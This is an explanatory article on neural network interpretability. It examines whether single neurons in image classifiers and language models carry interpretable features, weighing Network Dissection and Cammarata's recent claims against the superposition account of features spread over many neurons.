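# Do single neurons in a neural network carry interpretable features, and does this hold near the output?

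## Neurons, directions and layers: what the question asks

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed nonlinear function to that sum. The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights, so nobody decides in advance what a given neuron will stand for. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training.

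Early studies of image classifiers looked for features in single neurons and found many that seemed to match nameable things, along with others that seemed to respond to a mix of unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Because of cases like this, much of the field gave up on single neurons and looked for features in combinations of them, often using sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to find such combinations. The debate reopened in October 2026, when *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons in modern networks are readable after all. Two longer studies followed in November: *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, and *Returning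 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about what it would mean for a neuron to "carry" a feature, which depends on where the neuron sits and what happens to its activation next.

### An image through a convolutional classifier

AlexNet, which won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, has one of the simplest layouts of any well-known classifier. Its input is a photograph, stored as a grid of pixels with three colour values each. The first convolutional layer slides 96 filters across the grid, each a set of weights for a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the 363 values in the patch by the filter's weights, adds up the products and applies the nonlinearity. Each filter therefore produces a map of activations,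 which are high where the patch resembles the filter. This map is called a channel, and in a convolutional layer "a neuron" means one channel, because the same weights apply at every position.

Later convolutional layers treat the maps below them in the same way, and pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. By the end of the convolutional part, the photograph has become a 6 by 6 grid with 256 channels, or 9,216 numbers. Next come two dense layers of 4,096 neurons each, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron of the layer before. The second is AlexNet's last hidden layer. A final linear map turns its 4,096 activations into 1,000 logits, one score for each class, and softmax converts these scores into probabilities. InceptionV1 has no hidden dense layers on its main path. It averages each of its final 1,024 channels over the grid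 and computes the logits directly from those averages.

AlexNet's nonlinearity is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces any negative number by zero. Write x for the list of inputs, w for the neuron's weights and b for a constant:

activation = max(0, w · x + b)

The dot means multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results. A ReLU neuron's output is never negative, and it is zero unless the inputs match the weights well enough to make the sum positive.

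### A token through a transformer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they score every possible next token. Suppose the text so far ends in "once", which "again" could plausibly follow. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, first looks up a stored vector of 4,096 numbers for "once", called its embedding. This vector is the first state of the residual stream. The vector then goes through 32 blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "once" at the end of "she tried it once" comes to differ from the one for "once" at the start of a fairy tale. The MLP processes each position separately.

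Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it, and the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, makes this plain. With r for the residual stream, a for the output of attention and m for the output of the MLP, block i computes

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

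A transformer's neurons are inside its MLPs. In Llama 3.1 8B each MLP expands the 4,096 numbers into 14,336 hidden values. These hidden values, taken after the nonlinearity, are the neurons, 458,752 of them in the whole model. A second matrix, the down projection, then brings the 14,336 values back to 4,096 for adding to the stream. Each neuron's share in that sum is easy to isolate. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, put it, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, its own column of the down projection. That column is the neuron's output vector, w_out:

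contribution to the stream = activation × w_out

The context changes how much of w_out the neuron adds. It never changes w_out itself.

An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, there have been a hundred times as many neurons as dimensions, so the neurons' output vectors must overlap. Each neuron could still respond to one clear thing even though its output vector overlaps with others.

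### Gated neurons and their two poles

Older transformers use ReLU or a smooth relative of it. Many newer ones use a gated neuron, which computes two weighted sums instead of one and multiplies them together. Noam Shazeer proposed the commonest version, SwiGLU, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) names Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the language models built on it. Leaving out constants, a SwiGLU neuron's activation is

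activation = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). Some papers write Swish for SiLU and "up" for the second sum. For large positive z, SiLU is nearly z, and for large negative z it is nearly zero. In between it dips a little below zero, to about −0.28 at the lowest. The gate therefore behaves much like a ReLU. The second factor has no floor at all, and this is how the activation can become strongly negative:

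| Gate sum | Second sum | SiLU(gate sum) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3.93 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | 3.93 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |

The neuron adds its output vector to the stream when its activation is positive and subtracts it when its activation is negative. The two can happen in different contexts, so researchers often treat each sign as a separate unit, called a pole. Cammarata's headline estimates are counts of poles, not neurons. Which pole is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both w_in and w_out leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*).

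A neuron in the final layer of the open model OLMo-7B shows how much the signs can matter. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) found that its output vector lies close to the direction for the token "again", while its two input vectors both point roughly the opposite way. From the weights alone, they expected the two sums to have the same sign most of the time, which would make the activation positive. They then ran the model on about 20 million tokens of text. In 67.7% of cases the gate was positive and the second sum negative, so the neuron pushed "again" down. The strongest of these cases mostly came just before some other adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "later". Both sums were negative in 17.34% of cases, which made the activation positive, so the neuron pushed "again" up. Only these cases showed a clear link to "again", and the strongest came where "again" was the right next token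 or a plausible one, often after "once". They saw no obvious pattern in the other two combinations. Listing only the largest activations, the usual way to inspect a neuron, would have missed the link to "again".

### Features, directions and privileged bases

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input or of the upcoming output that a network represents, such as "dog snout" or "the next word is a verb". A direction is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. If two neurons have activations 2 and 1, the direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The direction with weights (1, 0) is the first neuron. Every neuron is therefore a direction, and the dispute is over whether the directions a network uses to represent features tend to be single neurons.

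If a layer's axes were interchangeable with any other set of axes, there would be no reason to expect single neurons to carry interpretable features. Whether the axes are interchangeable depends on what the network does with the layer's activations, and an example with two neurons is enough to show how.

ReLU acts on each neuron's coordinate separately, which makes these coordinates special, and researchers say the layer has a privileged basis. For example, if the weighted sums of two neurons are (5, −5), ReLU turns them into (5, 0). Rotating the pair first, by the rule that sends (x, y) to (0.6x − 0.8y, 0.8x + 0.6y), loses no information because the rotation can be reversed, but it changes what the layer computes. The pair becomes (7, 1), ReLU leaves both positive numbers unchanged, and rotating back gives (5, −5) instead of (5, 0). A gated layer also has a privileged basis, since each gate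 multiplies only the value it is paired with.

Suppose a two-dimensional residual stream is in the state (5, −5). A neuron in the next MLP takes a weighted sum of it with weights (2, 1), which gives 2 × 5 + 1 × (−5) = 5. Rotate the stream to (7, 1) and the weights, by the same rule, to (0.4, 2.2). The sum is 0.4 × 7 + 2.2 × 1 = 5 again. If every matrix that takes from the stream or adds to it were rotated this way, the model would give the same outputs even though every coordinate of the stream had changed. The choice of coordinates is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect coordinate 1 to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues draw this conclusion only for transformers. ResNets, which are image classifiers that also keep a running sum, apply a nonlinearity to that sum.

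Trained models only partly fit this theory. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times those of any other, which should not happen if the axes were arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 dimensions, and found 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates in a typical layer. When they randomly rotated a finished model's weights, its performance hardly changed, so the model did not depend on those axes. When they trained new models with random rotations between the stream and the layers, the models learned just as well and the outliers vanished from the stream. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the step for each weight separately and so makes training depend on the choice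 of axes. A later experiment, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation. Small models trained with Adam developed extreme outliers, while identical models trained with plain gradient descent and momentum did not. The stream's axes can therefore acquire some structure as a by-product of training, although the architecture does not require it.

The architecture gives MLP neurons a privileged basis, which makes it possible for features to line up with single neurons and perhaps makes this more likely. That is a reason to look for such features, but whether they do line up with neurons has to be tested empirically.

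### Responding, reading and using

A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. These definitions are loose because the label can depend on what one counts as a single concept, as Tigges and colleagues note, and inputs that seem unrelated may have something in common. Superposition is the idea that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting directions overlap. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues that polysemanticity is an observation and superposition is one of several explanations for it.

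*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a 2026 paper, lists five tests that researchers use to decide whether to call a neuron monosemantic, including whether it fires on a coherent set of inputs, has a short description and plays a single causal role. The same neuron can pass one test and fail another. To ask whether neurons carry features, we need to distinguish only three claims, which are often made together.

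In one sense, a neuron carries a feature if it *responds* to it, meaning that its activation tends to be higher when the feature is present. Researchers usually establish this by running many inputs through the network and looking at those that activate the neuron most.

Another possible meaning is that the feature is *readable* from the neuron, so that someone who saw only the activation could tell whether the feature was there. A neuron can respond to a feature without meeting this standard. Suppose a neuron fires on 90% of pictures with a dog snout and on 5% of pictures without one. If one picture in a hundred has a snout, only about 15% of the neuron's firings are on snouts. A neuron can also be informative about something other than what drives it. For example, one that responds to grass would help an observer guess that a picture shows a cow. Researchers test for readable information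 with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations.

The last is that the network *uses* the neuron for the feature, meaning that later layers depend on its activation for computations that involve the feature. The grass neuron might have no effect on the score for "cow". Researchers test this by changing the activation, for instance by setting it to zero (an ablation), and checking how the output changes.

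Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others, and a neuron can look interpretable by its effect on the output but not by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that adds the token "John" both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. It does this when its activation is negative, so it adds w_out with the sign reversed. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by what activates it, but it does one thing if judged by what it contributes. An automatic description of when it activates never mentions "John". Both judgements are correct, so anyone asking whether this neuron is interpretable has to specify whether they mean what activates it or what it contributes.

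### Why the layers next to the output might differ

How a network uses most of its neurons is hard to establish, because their activations pass through further nonlinearities before reaching the output. A neuron in the middle of AlexNet may raise the score for "tabby cat" in one picture and lower it in another, depending on which later neurons are above zero.

In the last hidden layer that complication is gone. Only one linear map separates the activations from the logits:

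logit for class k = sum over neurons i of (weight from i to k × activation of i) + constant

If a neuron in the last hidden layer has activation 3, a weight of 0.5 to "tabby cat" and a weight of −0.2 to "sports car", it adds 1.5 to the "tabby cat" score and subtracts 0.6 from the "sports car" score, whatever else is in the image. You can read its direct effect on every class from its weights.

Transformers are a little different, because the residual stream is a sum and every neuron's output vector has a direct path to the unembedding. A neuron in an early block also feeds every later block, and those blocks may build on its contribution or cancel it. A neuron in the last block has only the direct path, so its effect on the logits is its activation times a fixed list of token scores, apart from a final rescaling of the whole vector.

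Neurons near the output need not be the most readable in the network, or each be tied to a class or a word. A linear map can take its value from any direction as easily as from a single neuron, and training rewards the scores, however the layer produces them. AlexNet has 4,096 neurons in its last hidden layer for 1,000 classes, which is enough for several neurons per class, but nothing requires that arrangement. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in its last MLP for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, too few for each token to have its own neuron. When Cammarata and colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata now attributes that result to faults in the network's architecture and to weak tools.

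## The case that single neurons are meaningful units

One way to interpret a neuron in an image classifier is to look at the pictures that activate it most and name what they have in common. Early researchers found neurons for table lamps, bicycle wheels and people this way. But the method is subjective, because a person can find something in common among almost any set of pictures. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) reduced this subjectivity by scoring every neuron against a fixed list of concepts. It then tested whether single neurons score better than random mixtures of neurons.

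### Scoring neurons against a fixed list

They first merged five labelled image collections into one, called Broden. Its labels cover 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 object parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, and the others to specific pixels.

Next they ran all the images through a network and recorded each neuron's map of activations. For each neuron they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarged the map to the size of the image and kept the region above the threshold, as if the neuron were marking where its concept appears. Then they compared this region with the labelled region for every concept, using a score called intersection over union:

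IoU = area in both regions / area in at least one of them

The areas are totals over many images. A neuron counted as a detector for its best concept if that concept scored above 0.04. A layer's score was the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

A cutoff of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose the neuron's region and the labelled region each cover 100 squares. An overlap of 8 squares gives 8 / (100 + 100 − 8) = 0.042, which passes. The cutoff is low partly because the threshold lets a neuron mark only a few positions, so it cannot cover much of a large object. A neuron that marked a tenth of every sky and nothing else would score only 0.1, even though every position it marked was sky. Other cutoffs changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of the networks stable, so the comparisons between networks are more reliable than the counts.

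Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters saw 15 image patches that strongly activated a neuron and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The table shows how many neurons had a human-written description that raters accepted, and how often raters also accepted the automatic label for those neurons.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons with an accepted human description | Share of layer | Automatic label also accepted |
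|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

From the second layer on, the share of units that people could describe rises with depth. Colours and textures dominate the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appear in the fifth. The automatic labels do worst in the first layer, for which Broden has few suitable words. The method needs a map of where each unit responds in the image, so it only works up to the last convolutional layer and not on AlexNet's dense layers.

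### Rotating the axes

These scores would be weak evidence that single neurons are meaningful units if every other direction in the layer scored just as well. This was plausible because Szegedy and colleagues had reported in 2013 that random combinations of neurons were as interpretable as single ones.

To test this, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of the fifth layer's 256 neurons, which turned each coordinate into a mixture of all 256. A network that reverses the rotation before the next layer gives exactly the same outputs as the original. After the rotation, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, whereas it should have stayed about the same if concepts were spread evenly over all directions. They also tried partial rotations, and the loss grew with the size of the rotation.

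So training had put many concepts on or near the neuron axes, although the architecture did not require it. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion. But the experiment compares neurons only with random directions, so it doesn't show whether directions found by searching would do even better. It also tests only what neurons respond to, not what the network uses them for.

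The alignment also depends on how a network learns. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, barely changed the scene classifier's accuracy (50.5% against 50.0%) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for a network to rotate its axes.

### Sentiment, Spider-Man and curves

Two results from OpenAI suggested that a single neuron can also represent something more abstract than an object. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found one neuron that tracked whether a review was positive or negative. In 2021 Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. They found "multimodal" neurons, including one that responded to photographs of spiders, pictures of Spider-Man and the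 written word "spider", even though these inputs have almost nothing in common at the pixel level.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made the most thorough case that particular neurons are meaningful units. The researchers studied a family of neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 that respond to curves, each at a different angle. Images optimised to activate these neurons showed curves, and so did the photographs that activated them most. The neurons also responded as expected to artificial curves. When the researchers gradually rotated a picture, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next angle rose.

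Researchers also studied how curve neurons connect to other neurons. Each curve neuron gets its input from simpler curve neurons arranged along the same arc, and the later neurons that depend on it detect circles, spirals and other curved things. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow this pattern of connections, and the result closely mimicked the original neurons. This evidence covers both what the neurons respond to and what the network uses them for, but it does not rule out a curve neuron occasionally firing for something else.

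Olah and colleagues wrote that thousands of hours of such work had convinced them that neurons are typically understandable, even if other directions are sometimes the better unit. Some neurons puzzled them at first, including a family that turned out to respond to fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object in front of an out-of-focus background. Cammarata's later argument also relies on the experience that a neuron can look incoherent until someone finds the right description.

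### Two counterexamples and how Cammarata now reads them

*Zoom In* also contained the two examples that did most to turn the field away from neurons. One was 4e:55, a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues reported that it also responds to cat legs, and they said explicitly that it was not detecting a subtle feature shared by cats and cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to read, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, there are 25 possible connections to consider instead of one.

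The other was a circuit involving a neuron in layer 4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the car signal seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than feeding a dedicated car neuron. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. A later layer can still separate the two signals as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture.

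The first premise of *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that both readings were wrong. If the network were storing the car signal in dog neurons, a later part of the network would have to read that combination back out, and Cammarata now reports that none does. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, writes that Cammarata traced gradients and cut connections with the help of AI agents, and found that the supposed dog neurons respond to any object that faces the camera and looks symmetrical. A car signal that passes through them picks up the information "seen from the front" and goes on to later circuits for cars and for dogs. InceptionV1's training images contain far more dogs than cars, so when researchers optimised an image to activate one of these neurons, the image drifted towards dogs.

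He similarly interprets neuron 4e:55 as a detector of sharp V shapes. Cat and fox faces have this shape, as do the fronts of some cars, rising flames and the spread jets of a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress the neuron. According to 高, Cammarata found this by constraining the optimised images to produce activations close to those of real photographs, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron. On this account, the whiskers and fur in the older images were artefacts of the method. The V shape does not obviously explain the cat legs, unless they were artefacts too.

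This premise rests on Cammarata's reexamination of two examples in one network, both of which he helped make famous. He adds that he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure for superposition. This weakens the original argument for superposition but does not show that superposition is absent, even in InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders can split some of this network's polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts, which is hard to explain if each neuron already detected only one thing.

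### Neurons that branch

Cammarata's second premise is that neurons grow by what he calls recursive generalization, which would explain without superposition why a neuron responds to several things. A neuron starts with one pattern and extends to related ones, and each of these can lead to further extensions. His main example is a neuron in a language model that at first detected "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last of these patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

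In 高's visual version, a neuron might begin by firing on yellow rapeseed flowers, then extend by colour to other yellow things, by shape to balls, and by setting to dogs in flower fields, until it also fires on broccoli. Cammarata traces the idea to a little-noticed part of the 2021 paper on CLIP. CLIP's spider neuron fits the pattern well.

He bases the premise on watching neurons during training, which he had not done in 2021. He reports that the pattern has held wherever he has looked since. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original architecture, whose deep layers are still messy after training, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He concluded that they had come to respond to too many features, but that the additional features were closely related to the ones they already responded to.

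Cammarata argues that why concepts share a neuron matters more than how many share it. If a network combined concepts only because they rarely occur together, it could have combined them in many other ways that work almost as well, and researchers would learn almost nothing from seeing which concepts share a neuron. They would first have to separate the concepts, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. If the concepts in a neuron are related, researchers can study the neuron directly, even when its description is long. A neuron can therefore be "clean", in the sense of the essay's title, and still do more than one thing, though he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

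### What happens when neurons are scarce

Cammarata's third premise is that a network with fewer neurons learns coarser concepts instead of using more superposition. For example, a small network has one neuron for all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. This matters because superposition is supposed to be a response to a shortage of neurons, so it should be more common in smaller networks. He bases the premise on versions of a modernised InceptionV1 that he trained across a 300-fold range of sizes and found broadly interpretable throughout.

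In a more extreme test, he cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network, according to DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay. The layer, 3b, had contained the curve detectors, and 高 notes that signals cannot bypass it. The ten neurons did not become random mixtures of features. One covered curves and rings in general, replacing about ten of the old single-angle detectors, and two others covered round shapes.

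Network Dissection contains a weaker result in the same direction. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons, they found detectors for many more concepts. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 neurons added few new concepts.

The ten-neuron experiment is striking, but restricting a late layer to a few neurons would be a harder test for superposition, because the features there are rare and specific. Packing two features into the same neurons works when they seldom occur together, as with cars and dogs. Curves and circles appear in almost every photograph, often side by side, so a network would gain little by packing them this way. The comparison across network sizes does include late layers, but the evidence there is Cammarata's judgement that the neurons stay readable.

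Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, reaches a related conclusion about language models with a different argument. Linsefors thinks that a transformer working near full capacity does compress features into overlapping directions (superposition), but in the residual stream and not in the MLP neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Overlap also creates noise, because each feature slightly disturbs the others. If the neurons were in superposition as well, Linsefors expects that the noise would be too great and that correcting it would probably use more resources than superposition saved. This argument is about efficiency, and it doesn't rule out a neuron responding to several related things.

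### Could any mixture count as related?

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its weakest point is the word "related". The examples so far include relations of shape, pose, colour, setting, spelling and meaning. His Titanic neuron adds another kind. It seemed to respond to unrelated things, but in many of these cases it was detecting that "boat" was about to come next, which his tool had missed because it covered only earlier text. That may well be right. But if two inputs can be related through any of these properties or through the next word, and a chain can have several links, almost any two inputs count as related. For example, a neuron that fired on dogs and tax forms would fit the hypothesis, since dogs need licences and licences involve forms.

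Bau and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing their list of concepts in advance and scoring random directions the same way as neurons. The equivalent here would be to shuffle together the responses of unrelated neurons and see how often a judge still finds a chain that connects them. If the judge usually succeeds, finding such a chain for a real neuron is not evidence that the neuron is meaningful.

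Even a description that accurately predicts when a neuron activates may list unrelated things. DeepTech reports a test on 200 random neurons, in which an AI agent used written descriptions to produce new texts that should activate each neuron, along with similar texts that should not. For the descriptions that could be tested, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, against 11% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions are informative. But "fires on dogs and on tax forms" would also be an informative description, and the agent could write texts to match it, so the test does not show that the things in a description belong together.

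Cammarata's better reply is that a neuron's development can be followed through training. Recursive generalization implies that the neuron responds to "iy" first, then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". If the network were packing unrelated things together, the new response could appear with no intermediate step. The order in which the responses appeared can be checked, so a chain that someone made up afterwards can be shown to be wrong.

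This makes the hypothesis testable, but the test could be stricter. Every "diy" contains "iy", so "iy" is the more common pattern, and networks tend to learn common patterns early, so some chains would appear in the expected order by chance. Someone also has to decide which concepts count as neighbours. A more convincing test would be to predict from a half-trained network which offshoots each neuron is likely to grow, and then continue training. Another option is to train the same network several times from different random starting points. Arbitrary packing should combine different concepts each time, whereas growth along real relations should keep producing similar combinations.

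In some models, neurons may also look coherent mainly because of how the model sorts tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that the neurons in these experts look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. This does not affect the estimate for Qwen3-32B, which has no router. inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model that Goodfire studied in its companion paper, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. A separate study to test the 90% estimate is still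 to come.

The companion paper is more cautious than the essay's title. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. They argue that a neuron's important firings serve a few functions, which a short description can cover. They judge a neuron by its role in the network before asking whether the texts that activate it look alike. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata has also said that some readers took his claims too far and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

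## The case that features are directions spread over many neurons

Early researchers labeled a neuron by looking at the images that activated it most. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues pointed out that the same procedure works for any direction in a layer. If φ(x) is the layer's activations on image x, inspecting neuron i means finding the images with the largest φ(x) · e_i, where e_i has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random vector, which gave every neuron a random weight, and looked at the top images again.

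They tried this on a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then on AlexNet, using images that the networks had not seen in training. On MNIST, one neuron's top images were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction's top images were digits with a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top images for a random direction also seemed to have as much in common as those for a single neuron. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole, and that individual neurons are no more meaningful than other directions in it.

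### Why random directions can look meaningful

This seems to contradict the rotation test in Network Dissection, where replacing AlexNet's fifth-layer neurons with random mixtures of them removed 80% of the concept detectors. Szegedy and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, while the rotation test used one trained on scenes. Training data does not explain the difference, though, because *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeats the rotation on an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and again finds a significant loss.

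A better explanation is that top images are a weak test. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations of about (5, 1) for dogs and (1, 5) for cars. The direction with weights (0.6, 0.8) has the value 3.8 for dogs and 4.6 for cars. Its top images are all cars, so it looks like a car detector, although it responds almost as strongly to dogs. If a layer gives similar images similar activations, the top images for almost any direction will resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis does not explain how a network behaves on the rest of its inputs. Network Dissection scored all activations above a threshold against a fixed list of concepts, which is a harder test for a direction that mixes concepts to pass.

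The studies also cover different layers: Network Dissection stops at the last convolutional layer, while Szegedy and colleagues made their claim about the last feature layer, which in AlexNet is dense. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes neurons in AlexNet's hidden dense layers that respond to a variety of concepts, including one whose optimised image combined a yellow dog with a bathtub. If a layer's neurons already respond to mixtures of concepts, combining those neurons makes the result little harder to interpret.

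The two results are therefore compatible, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) supports both. It found that random directions in InceptionV1 often seemed interpretable, but less often than neurons. A stronger view is that networks represent features along *particular* directions, most of which are neither random nor single neurons. A comparison with random directions cannot refute this view, but its supporters have to explain why a network would use such directions, and then find them.

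### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard explanation of why a feature does not need its own neuron. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick up a feature stored along any direction of the previous layer in a single step. Word embeddings already seemed to work this way: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", although no single coordinate stands for gender or royalty.

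Using directions also lets a layer represent more features than it has neurons. A layer with n neurons has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. The drawback is interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. The toy model is meant to show when the benefit of representing more features outweighs this interference.

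Its input x is a list of made-up features. Each is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses them into a shorter list h and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Training minimises the squared error (x_i − x′_i)², summed over the features and weighted by each feature's importance.

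With five features and two hidden dimensions, the number of features the model stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

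Three features in two dimensions are enough to see why. Place their directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its strength from the recovered values of the other two. With b = 0 and active features at strength 1, the model computes:

| Active features | Hidden values h | Before the ReLU | Recovered |
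|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network reconstructs a single active feature exactly because the ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features are active at once, it reconstructs each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely.

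Whether the triangle gives a smaller error than dropping one feature depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others. Storing two features perfectly and dropping the third gives an average squared error of p. The triangle's squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, which averages 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. If p is 0.05, the triangle's average error is about 0.004, against 0.05 for dropping a feature. If p is 0.5, the triangle does slightly worse, at 0.56 against 0.5.

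The first hidden number in the triangle rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, so anyone who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. But it is not quite a neuron in the usual sense, because the ReLU acts on the output rather than on h, and the model would work equally well with the triangle rotated to any angle. The basic model is therefore closer to a transformer's residual stream than to its MLP neurons. Linsefors, who expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, could accept this model entirely. Elhage and colleagues also trained small networks that computed absolute values in superposition, so superposition can support computation as well as storage. They say it is very unclear how much of their work carries over to real networks.

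The toy model predicts which features share a dimension. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, and features that often occur together tended to be perpendicular. In Cammarata's account of recursive generalization, features share a neuron because they are related. Training a network several times and checking whether the same combinations return would not cleanly separate the two explanations. The data determine which features occur together, so superposition could also produce some of the same combinations each time.

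### Forcing features into single neurons

If language models gain from spreading features over many neurons, then making this harder should hurt them. An experiment by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, bears on this, although its purpose was to make neurons easier to read. They replaced the usual nonlinearity with one called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, so large values suppress small ones. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

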